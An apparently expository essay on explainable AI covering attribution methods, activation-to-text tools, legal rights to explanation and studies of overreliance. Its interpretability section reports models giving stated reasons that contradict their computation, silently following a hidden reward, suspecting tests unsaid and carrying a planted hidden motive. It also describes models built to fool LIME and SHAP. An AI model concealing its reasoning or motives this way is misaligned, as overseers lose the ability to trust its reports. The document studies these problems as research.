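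With a prompt of 200 tokens, there are 60,000 scores. Adding up the SHAP scores gives each prompt token one score for the whole reply, but a token that adds 3 to one prediction and subtracts 3 from another gets zero. The total also measures the probability of the reply's exact wording, so if someone asks for a polite letter, the word "polite" may score higher than the facts that determined the letter's content.

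Written reasoning adds another difficulty. Suppose a model writes reasoning in favour of answer B 90% of the time with a hint and 20% of the time without it. After writing that reasoning, the model answers B 98% of the time, whether or not the prompt contains the hint. When it doesn't write that reasoning, it never answers B. The hint raises the overall probability of B from about 20% to about 88%. But if the software keeps the reasoning fixed while it deletes words from the prompt, the probability stays at 98% and the hint gets a score of zero.

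To find the hint's full effect, the software must let the model write new reasoning each time. That reasoning varies between runs, so estimating a percentage to within 10 points takes about 100 runs. Removing each of 20 sentences in turn would take 2,000 runs, plus 100 for the original prompt, and would still miss sentences that matter only in combination.

Deleting words from a prompt also can't show how a model would respond to different words. Suppose a prompt asks for a salary recommendation for someone called Maria. One model ignores the name, and another behaves identically except that it recommends a higher salary whenever the name is John. Both give the same output for every text we can make by deleting words from the prompt, so their SHAP scores are identical. An auditor who wants to know whether the name matters needs to replace it and run the model again.

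### Attribution graphs

Word scores don't show how the network got from the prompt to the answer. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network's parts work together to produce its output. At each token and layer, the network's internal state is a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers often train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as "ends in 91".

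An attribution graph shows how much the active features contributed to each other and to one output token. The method holds fixed the network's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The remaining links between features are then linear, so their slopes give the contributions exactly, as in the linear credit model. But the graph can't explain why the attention took the form it did, and the attention may change with a different prompt. The graph also leaves out any part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

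A graph of a model's computation can contradict the model's own explanation of its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59. The graph showed one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had carried the one, the standard school method.

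In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. A user would naturally assume that the number came from the tool, but the attribution graph indicated that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and then relied on it more strongly than on the tool.

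Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Each graph also describes only one prompt, so we can't infer from the addition example how the model would add two much longer numbers.

A description that held for every prompt would have to start from the network's weights, but these can mislead too. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a large weight can connect two features that never occur together in real text, so the connection appears to have a role that it doesn't. Anthropic's researchers had previously found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens. They suspected that these were a side effect of packing more features into the network than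 it can keep apart.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for this packing and that most neurons are understandable without a second model, even in networks with trillions of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis. If it's right, researchers may not need the dictionary and could avoid its errors. But someone who understands every neuron separately still has to work out what billions of connections do together.

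### Turning internal activity into text

Natural language autoencoders, the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, describe an activation in ordinary sentences. They use two modified copies of the language model. One turns an activation h into a text z, and the other tries to reconstruct h from z alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

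share recovered = 1 − E‖h − ĥ(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where ĥ(z) is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. The share is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average and 1 if it is perfect.

After the two copies' preliminary training on summaries of the preceding text, the share of variation captured was 0.3 to 0.4. Full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. So the texts capture much of each activation but miss 20% to 40% of the variation, which could matter for the answer. The score also doesn't measure whether any particular sentence is true.

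The two copies could in principle score well by developing a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Yet many of the sentences are false. The texts sometimes quote phrases that aren't in the prompt, and the rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training. Themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. But these checks covered only claims about the prompt, which anyone can verify by reading it. The claims people care about concern the model's reasoning, and those are much harder to check.

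The researchers therefore edited some of the texts to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. In one experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but added a line of code to its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the texts describing its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those texts and fed the difference back into the network, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the texts had captured something that influenced the answer. In another experiment, they tried to make the model end a rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit" and succeeded only about half the time.

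The method has also helped researchers find causes they could confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The method's texts referred to that language long before the model used it, as if the user were a native speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies, and they found such data.

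Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that a model suspected a test without writing so. It found them on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations with users who had allowed their data to be used for training. These percentages are useful for comparing situations, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found suspicion less often than the model expressed it in its written reasoning. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply, which partly explains the gap, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion showed no sign of it. If a theme is missing from the descriptions, that is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't represent it.

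Anthropic also gave the method to an AI auditor investigating a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% when it had only other tools. This is a large improvement, but at least 85% of attempts still failed. When the method was applied to a later layer instead, the descriptions mentioned some of the odd behaviours that the motive produced, but not the motive itself.

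At 300 tokens per description, reading a 10,000-token conversation this way would produce 3 million tokens of text for a single layer. Researchers can ask narrower questions instead. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar models, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%, and the models sometimes gave confident but invented answers. A question can also suggest its own answer, a problem that unprompted descriptions avoid.

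The Jacobian lens, a tool that needs less compute, reads out concepts by averaging slopes over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that very noisy slopes at some positions corrupted the average. Their improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but it still uses a single linear map for each layer.

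Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. For years, its main goal was to understand neural networks' mechanisms completely. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that this had proven difficult, and that the team would focus on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Turning internal activity into text is one of the more promising directions, and Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models. Lindsey adds that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

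### Which of the earlier limits apply

Word scores hide interactions, as the scores for the AND and OR models did. Two words in a prompt can get the same scores whether the reply requires both or either one is enough. The scores also depend on the baseline, because deleting a word and replacing it with a neutral one are different comparisons.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues can cover integrated gradients on text, because a language model turns each token into a list of numbers and its output varies continuously with them. But the theorem then concerns small changes to those numbers, and most of these changes don't correspond to any word. Günther and colleagues' main proofs don't carry over directly, because they rely on random inputs never sharing an exact value, and texts often share words. The example of Maria and John establishes a similar limit much more simply for replacing one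 word with another.

Neither theorem covers a model's own account of its answers, because both concern explanations that a fixed procedure computes from the function. But a language model could pair any pattern of answers with any stated reasons, so someone who knows nothing else about the model can't use its reasons to rule out any pattern of answers. In practice, we also know that developers train these models on human writing, in which reasons and conclusions usually fit together. Experiments such as the one with hints measure how much this helps, and they have to be repeated for new models.

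The theorems leave open whether their limits apply to explanations of internal mechanisms, because they treat a model only as a function. Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, and attribution graphs and descriptions of activations depend on those differences. The limits on length do apply, including the conflict that Suzuki and Wang proved between short explanations and complete faithfulness. A text of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold at most about 8,300 bits. The activation for one token at one layer, if it has 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each, takes up 128,000 bits, so a text of that length can't specify every possible activation exactly.

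Someone with access to a network's weights might also be able to prove a bound on how much its slope can change, which would make its gradients informative. Attribution graphs and descriptions of activations don't provide such a bound. If they suggest that a model would answer differently under a different instruction, researchers still have to test this by changing the instruction and running the model.

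## Can these explanations satisfy a legal right to an explanation?

A refused loan applicant can't run the lender's model to see what would have changed the result, so they depend on what the law requires the lender to tell them. In the EU, the main rule is Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

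The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, but the company invoked trade secrecy. It had told CK only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that heard the case, the score it sent her suggested very good credit standing, which doesn't fit with the refusal.

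An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the company disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after it scored her. Together, these disclosures would have come close to a complete explanation of the model.

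The Court of Justice chose a different standard. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court added that, for a credit profile like CK's, a national court could accept information about how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result.

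That comes close to describing a counterfactual or an ICE curve. SHAP scores don't provide this information, as the AND and OR models showed. But the Court offered this information as one acceptable form of explanation and didn't specify how many changes a company has to report.

Trade secrecy can limit what the applicant sees, but the company must still give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Companies do have reason to worry about disclosure, since a single nearest counterfactual can reveal the whole approval boundary of a linear model.

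### Article 86 after the Digital Omnibus

Under the EU's AI Act, people have a second right, to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness. Unlike the GDPR right, it can therefore apply when a loan officer makes the final decision after seeing the model's score.

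Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the umbrella group of Europe's consumer organisations, interprets this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. An article from the research programme AlgoSoc also predicts that the GDPR will limit Article 86's practical effect.

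It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council's Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is formally in force because it is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus didn't postpone. The remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide for companies.

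But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. One could reply that Annex III already lists credit assessment, and that lawmakers postponed companies' duties, not people's remedies. A lender has a stronger argument in the amended Article 111(2). For high-risk systems in use before the postponed date, the Act applies to operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. (Separate rules cover prohibited practices and systems for public authorities.) Every credit model that banks use today fits this description. Read literally, the provision means that Article 86 won't bind a bank until it introduces a new model or substantially redesigns an old one after December 2027. The Omnibus doesn't address this consequence, so a court may have to resolve it.

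For now, the GDPR gives an EU applicant a much stronger basis for seeking an explanation, although that law may change too. In August 2026, the European Parliament was still considering draft amendments to the GDPR (Kowalski, *AI Act*, 2026). The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board have also been preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in June that they could adopt the final version by the end of the year.

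### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they used AI. The reasons must be specific and the principal ones, so "you didn't reach the qualifying score" isn't enough. But under the official commentary on the regulation, lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. They can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

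The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, has confirmed that the duty covers algorithmic decisions. According to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, the CFPB's ruling makes a lender responsible for the notice even if another company supplied the model. The CFPB withdrew many rules and guidance documents in 2025, so lenders can't assume that all its earlier statements about AI still stand, but the duty doesn't depend on that guidance.

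Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which concerns refusal notices. However, one of them removed the "effects test", under which a policy that looked neutral could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than others. An applicant who learns from the stated reasons that such a policy led to the refusal now has a weaker claim under Regulation B.

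### One refused loan

Suppose a lender's model adds up points for three features and approves anyone with at least 700. Our applicant has 620.

| | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 150 | 190 | 180 |
| Debt | 160 | 175 | 205 |
| Payment record | 310 | 315 | 320 |
| Total | 620 | 680 | 705 |

The commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose how to select the principal reasons and gives two example methods. A lender can look for the features on which the applicant is furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who barely passed. For a model that adds up points, these differences are exactly the interventional SHAP scores for two baselines. With the first baseline, the scores are −40 for income, −15 for debt and −5 for the payment record, so the main reason is income. With the second,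 they are −30, −45 and −10, so the main reason is debt. Both answers are correct and appear to be lawful, but they would probably lead the applicant to make different plans.

Neither list shows how to gain the missing 80 points. Suppose the lender searches for a counterfactual and finds that the model would have approved the applicant with a debt of £4,000 instead of £12,000. This explanation gives a change that would have led to a different result, as the Court of Justice suggested. But it leaves out income, even though a higher income might also have been enough.

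The applicant may have a different plan in mind, such as repaying £3,000 and working a few more hours. The lender can enter those values and run the model again. If the repayment adds 25 points and the extra income adds 15, the total score is 660, and the applicant learns that this plan isn't enough.

| What the lender must provide | SHAP scores | Counterfactual | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: how it actually used the person's data | Names the data, but not the effect of changing them | One change that would reverse the decision | The effect of every change tested |
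| Article 86: the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Possible main elements, nothing about the role | One element that could have changed the result, nothing about the role | Elements that matter among those tested, nothing about the role |
| Regulation B: the specific principal reasons | A ranking that depends on the baseline | May leave out a principal reason | No ranking without a further rule |

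Article 86 requires an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision. No explanation method can provide this, so the lender has to describe its own procedure, including whether a loan officer saw the score and was free to disregard it. Under the GDPR, a list of the data used, a few different counterfactuals and an offer to test the applicant's own plans would meet the Court's standard much better than SHAP scores. Regulation B is the easiest to satisfy with SHAP, mainly because it doesn't require the lender to explain what the reasons mean for the applicant.

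### How much is enough?

Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods can satisfy Article 86. Their theorems show that, for complex functions, common explanations rule out nothing about how the model treats other people. In the first version of their paper, they argue that legislators can't have intended explanations that reveal so little. They would want the lender to add information, such as a guarantee that the explanation also holds for similar applicants.

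Suzuki and Wang are more permissive. They conclude from their theorem about how long complete explanations have to be that governance should assume explanations are never completely faithful. That assumption is sensible for chatbots, but too general for lending. The points model above has a short complete explanation, and the expert in CK's case thought that Dun & Bradstreet could disclose its formula and intervals.

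European data protection regulators had accepted partial explanations before either paper appeared. In guidelines that the Court of Justice of the European Union relied on, they asked companies to find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision, but didn't require "disclosure of the full algorithm". The Court agreed, but required companies to explain the procedure "actually applied", so a company may omit details but can't describe a different, simpler procedure in place of the one it used.

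Whether a partial explanation is enough depends on what the applicant wants to do with it. The Court derived the GDPR right from the right to contest a decision. To contest a refusal over an incorrectly recorded debt, an applicant needs to know that the lender used the debt figure and that the correct figure would have changed the result. One counterfactual can show both. The theorems of Günther and colleagues concern what an explanation reveals about other people, so they don't count against this use.

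BEUC goes much further and proposes that people should be able to recognise from the explanation that the lender discriminated, used biased data or lacked effective human oversight. They could then complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. Discrimination usually comes to light when people compare how a model treats different applicants, so the objection of Günther and colleagues is very strong here. A local explanation of one refusal can't meet BEUC's aim. If the law adopts that aim, lenders would also have to publish approval and error rates for different groups.

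### When the lender has something to hide

So far, we have assumed that the lender wants to inform the applicant, but in a dispute it has reasons not to. In a 2022 paper, Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for the law's purposes when the two sides have opposing interests. Since no method is recognised as the correct one, the lender can pick whichever suits it, and the applicant can't prove that the choice was wrong.

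A lender can do this without lying. In the points example, it could hide the weight of debt by comparing the applicant with everyone instead of those who narrowly passed. Suppose it would rather not mention postcode, and each of five methods has a 50% chance of ranking postcode among the main reasons. If the methods were independent, at least one would leave it out 97% of the time. The results of real methods are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but the lender can also vary the baseline and other settings.

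Changing the model gives the lender even more control. The models that Dylan Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME and SHAP combine two rules:

output = biased rule, if the input looks like a real applicant

output = harmless rule, otherwise

LIME and SHAP run the model mostly on artificial inputs, so their scores largely reflect the harmless rule. Slack and colleagues later manipulated counterfactual explanations too. Günther and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues (2024) on developing models whose explanations always look harmless.

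Customers would find it very hard to uncover this by pooling their explanations because, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg noted, too few customers may fall in the region any one explanation covers.

A supervisory authority is in a better position, since the GDPR gives it the power to obtain all the information it needs. Without using the lender's explanations, it can run the model on pairs of realistic applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic. It would first have to make sure the lender had handed over the model it really uses. Recalculating a sample of past scores would be a good check, and the list of scores the expert proposed in CK's case could be used for this. Testing pairs would still miss discrimination through a stand-in such as postcode, so the authority would also need to compare outcomes between groups.

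Investigations of this kind often begin with a complaint. BEUC proposes that people first request an explanation and then complain if it suggests a breach of the law. CK had reason to be suspicious because the score she received contradicted the refusal. An applicant whose explanation is false but plausible would have little reason to complain.

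## How can people be kept to the conclusions an explanation supports?

Even when a lender is honest and its explanations are accurate, applicants can draw conclusions that don't follow from them. People interviewed about Alex's credit score repeatedly made this mistake, and seeing more explanations didn't reliably correct it. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that corrects a reader's mistaken inference before answering their question, and tested it online with 316 people.

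### Explaining what an explanation can't show

The chatbot, Explanation Navigator, has a short description of each explanation method, covering its purpose, how it works and what people can't infer from it. When a user asks a question, a language model compares it with the description of the explanation on the screen. If that explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot says why and shows one that can. For example, someone looking at ICE curves might ask which feature matters most. The chatbot replies that the curves show how the score changes as a feature's value changes, not how much each current value contributed, and displays SHAP scores. This design follows research on teaching, which found that students revise a misconception more readily when a text explains why it is wrong and gives the correct alternative.

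In the experiment, each participant saw either SHAP scores or ICE curves for people applying for a higher credit card limit. One group saw only the explanation, with a brief note on what it showed. A second group could also question a restricted chatbot, which pointed out the explanation's limits but didn't offer a second explanation. A third group used the full version. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. The researchers then took the chatbot away and asked everyone ten questions about two new applicants. The correct answer to six of these questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

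| Share of unanswerable questions that people recognised | SHAP scores | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot explained the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot also gave a suitable second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People also did better on the answerable questions, which would not have happened if they had simply chosen "cannot tell" more often. With SHAP scores, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to 79.2% with the restricted chatbot and to 80.4% with the full one. With ICE curves, the full chatbot raised it by 13.4 percentage points.

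Xuan and colleagues suggest that the second explanation helps because the contrast makes the limits of the original clearer. Extra practice probably doesn't explain much of this benefit, since people spent an average of 7.4 minutes with the full chatbot and 6.4 with the restricted one. The unaided group, however, finished the whole study in about 10 minutes, compared with about 16 for the others, and never had to come up with questions. Part of the chatbots' benefit over no chatbot may therefore come from people spending longer on the explanations.

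From the chatbot logs, the researchers estimate that 77.5% of the participants' own questions could not be answered from the explanation on the screen. These questions were most often about what the applicant could change when the explanation used SHAP scores, and about which features mattered most when it used ICE curves. Pointing out the limits also made SHAP scores less satisfying. People who used the restricted chatbot rated the scores as less detailed than the unaided group did, but people who used the full chatbot did not. A lender that cares about customer satisfaction might therefore prefer not to mention the limits unless it can offer a second explanation.

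Even with the full chatbot, people answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. They took the test immediately, and it covered the same kinds of misreading that the researchers had in mind when they wrote the chatbot's descriptions. We don't know whether people would remember the lesson a month later or apply it to a different chart. No group received a second explanation without the correction, and none received a printed list of conclusions to avoid, which would be the simplest remedy. The experiment used a single credit scenario, most participants knew little about AI, and it didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions.

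### Better decisions or more reliance?

Many other experiments have measured decisions, typically by giving everyone a model's predictions for a task and showing only some people explanations as well. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is genuine. People who had both predictions and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who had predictions alone. If the standard deviation of individual accuracy is 10 percentage points, explanations add less than one point.

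Even this may be an overestimate. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the benefit was 0.05 standard deviations, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer, Nitsche, Kühl and Vössing (2022), which covered only nine articles, found no significant benefit from adding explanations to predictions.

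A small gain in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that people have understood anything. Vasconcelos (2022) defines overreliance as accepting a wrong prediction and underreliance as rejecting a correct one. In a yes/no task, suppose a model is right with probability p, and people follow its correct predictions with probability a and its wrong ones with probability b. Then

accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b)

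If the model is right 70% of the time and an explanation makes people follow all its predictions 5 percentage points more often, accuracy rises by 0.7 · 5 − 0.3 · 5 = 2 points, even though people are no better at spotting the model's mistakes. If they follow correct predictions 3 points more often and wrong ones 7 points more often, accuracy doesn't change.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a student had passed a class or whether a person had a high income. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, and most also read its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations didn't measurably change the accuracy of people's judgments. People relied on the predictions more when they read neutral explanations, and their reliance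 on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations slightly increased how often people responded appropriately to advice, either by accepting correct advice or by overriding wrong advice. The increase was 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people didn't get better at overriding wrong advice. They did so 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the overall improvement as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

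Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased model that came with explanations, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias.

General warnings don't seem to solve the problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with AI advice. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but mostly without improving people's overall judgement of when to rely on the advice. This makes sense for the disclaimer, because a warning on every answer doesn't help people decide which answers to doubt.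 Another experiment in the review found less overreliance when an answer cited sources or when a wrong explanation contained inconsistencies, both of which give people something specific to check.

Feedback may help people learn when to trust an explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies and compared people working with a model against the better of the two alone. When people got explanations but no feedback on the correct answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they got both, it did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range for this estimate includes zero.

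This evidence is weak because only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none compared the same task with and without it. Marusich and colleagues told participants after each decision whether they had been right, but the reasons didn't improve accuracy. Participants may have needed more than 20 decisions to learn from the feedback. Lenders would find it harder to learn this way, since they rarely find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

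People may also need a better reason to study the explanation. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), changing the effort and rewards involved in engaging with explanations could reduce overreliance. This fits the experiment in which practitioners with explanation tools spent under five minutes on questions that took others 20. People will probably skip checking an explanation if that is harder than doing the task.

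### Matching the question to the evidence

Different questions need different evidence, and some need a new run of the model instead of an explanation.

| Question | Suitable evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which features counted in this decision? | Attribution scores, with the baseline and value function stated | What happens if a feature changes |
| What would a particular change do? | The model's output for the changed input, or an ICE curve for a single feature | The effect of other combinations of changes |
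| What could the person change? | Several counterfactuals | Whether a smaller change would be enough, unless the counterfactual is strong |
| How do other cases fare? | The model's outputs for a sample of them, or an anchor with its precision and coverage | Cases unlike those in the sample or outside the rule |
| Does the model use this feature at all? | Outputs for many cases before and after changing only that feature | Whether other features act as a stand-in for it |

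Suppose a lender uses a large model that nobody can read directly, but whose scores happen to follow a simple rule:

score = 600 + 3 · income − 10 · debt, if income is below 40

score = 600 + 3 · income − 5 · debt, if income is 40 or more

Income and debt are in thousands of pounds, and the lender approves anyone with at least 650 points. Our applicant earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and scores 570.

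**Which features counted?** The lender compares the applicant with a typical approved customer, who earns £40,000, owes £6,000 and scores 690. SHAP attributes −75 points to income and −45 to debt, which add up to the −120 difference between the applicant's score and the customer's. The lender can say that, compared with this customer, SHAP attributes more of the shortfall to income than to debt, but not that reducing the debt to £6,000 would raise the applicant's score by 45 points.

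**What would a particular change do?** The lender enters a debt of £6,000 and gets a score of 630, so the repayment would gain 60 points but not approval. An income of £40,000 would be enough, because the score jumps there from about 600 to 660. The ICE curve for income shows this jump if the lender plots it that far. The curve rises by only 3 points per £1,000 at first, so an applicant who extrapolates from that part might conclude that approval takes an income of almost £57,000.

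**What could the applicant change?** The model would approve the applicant with a debt of £4,000 or an income of £40,000. The applicant might prefer to change both, for example to an income of £35,000 and a debt of £5,000, which scores 655. In steps of £1,000, incomes from £30,000 to £40,000 and debts from zero to £12,000 give only 143 combinations, so the lender can test them all and list every one that works. With more features, the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test. The applicant can conclude that the current model would approve any listed combination if nothing else changed. The lender may replace the model before the applicant has repaid the debt, so the list doesn't guarantee a loan.

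**How do other applicants fare?** A friend of the applicant earns £42,000, owes £20,000 and scores 626. Repaying £6,000 would raise the friend's score by only 30 points, half what the applicant would gain, but the new score of 656 would be enough for approval. The applicant's ICE curve can't show this. To learn about a whole group, the lender could look for a rule, such as that the model refuses everyone who earns less than £40,000 and owes at least £7,000. If a large sample contains no exceptions, the lender can say that the model refuses almost everyone in this group. To say "everyone", it needs a proof that covers all possible applicants in the group. Here the formula provides that proof, because everyone in the group scores below 600 + 120 − 70 = 650.

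**Does the model use postcode at all?** The lender takes 3,000 past applications, replaces the postcode in each with a different one chosen at random, and runs the model again. If any score changes, the model uses postcode. If none changes, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such replacements would change a score. But it can't conclude that people from every area have the same chance of a loan, since incomes differ between areas. Attribution scores are less suitable for this question. Afroogh and colleagues note that correlations can lead explanations to make a model seem to depend on race when it depends on a less sensitive feature such as age.

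### Proposals for reform

The lender could avoid much of this work by using a model that people can read. Since 2019, Cynthia Rudin has argued for using such models in high-stakes decisions. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, also prefer models with explicit logic small enough for a person to follow, where feasible. An additive model with one curve per feature is a common choice. Its curve for debt shows how many points an applicant would gain by reducing their debt from £12,000 to £6,000, whatever their income.

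An additive model can't fully reproduce the loan rule above, because the effect of debt depends on income. For four applicants who earn £30,000 or £40,000 and owe £6,000 or £12,000, the best additive approximation misses each score by 7.5 points, but all four get the same decision as under the rule. The decision could change only for applicants whose scores are close to 650.

On real data, the accuracy lost by using a readable model depends on the task. Rudin argues that for tables of meaningful features, such as credit records, the difference is often negligible. A lender can check this by training a readable model and a complex one on the same loans, then comparing them on loans left out of the training data. If the readable model makes one more mistake per 100 decisions, it makes 1,000 more per 100,000 applicants, and the lender has to weigh these against the benefits of a model it can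 read. Developers of language models don't have this choice yet, because nobody knows how to build a readable model that does the same work.

A readable model removes the need for an approximate explanation, but people may still need help using it. In the study with 200 people, participants misread even complete displays of simple models.

Bordt and colleagues want researchers to start from a question and design a method to answer it. They compare feature importance with computability. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several definitions of what a procedure can compute and proved them equivalent, which was good evidence that they captured the same idea. Definitions of feature importance give conflicting results, so researchers would do better to replace "importance" with narrower questions.

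Narrower explanation methods would be easier to interpret correctly, but users would need more of them. Users would also need help choosing the next explanation, since most of the questions people asked the chatbot went beyond the one they were looking at. Bordt and colleagues accept that many explanation methods, like other statistics, require some expertise. It is reasonable to expect that expertise of a developer but not of a loan applicant, who would need a trained adviser or a tool like Explanation Navigator.

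Moshkovitz and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper that researchers should put less effort into new methods until they have worked out what explanations are for and how to test them. Of the 617 papers in their survey, 77% proposed a new method but only 11% included a study with users. The 34 researchers and practitioners they questioned often chose a method because it was easy to use (53%) or popular (47%), and 29% cited rigorous research. Almost a quarter either hadn't checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were.

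One objection is that useful methods often come before the theory, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because its predictions kept getting more accurate, while explainability has nothing comparable. Haag's results support this reply, since explanations barely improved decisions in the best studies. Still, 76% of the people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Some of that benefit may be real, because Haag didn't cover uses such as debugging. But practitioners' own impressions are weak evidence, since others have confidently misread explanation charts. The experiment with 316 people suggests one possible measure of progress, the share of unsupported conclusions that readers recognise.

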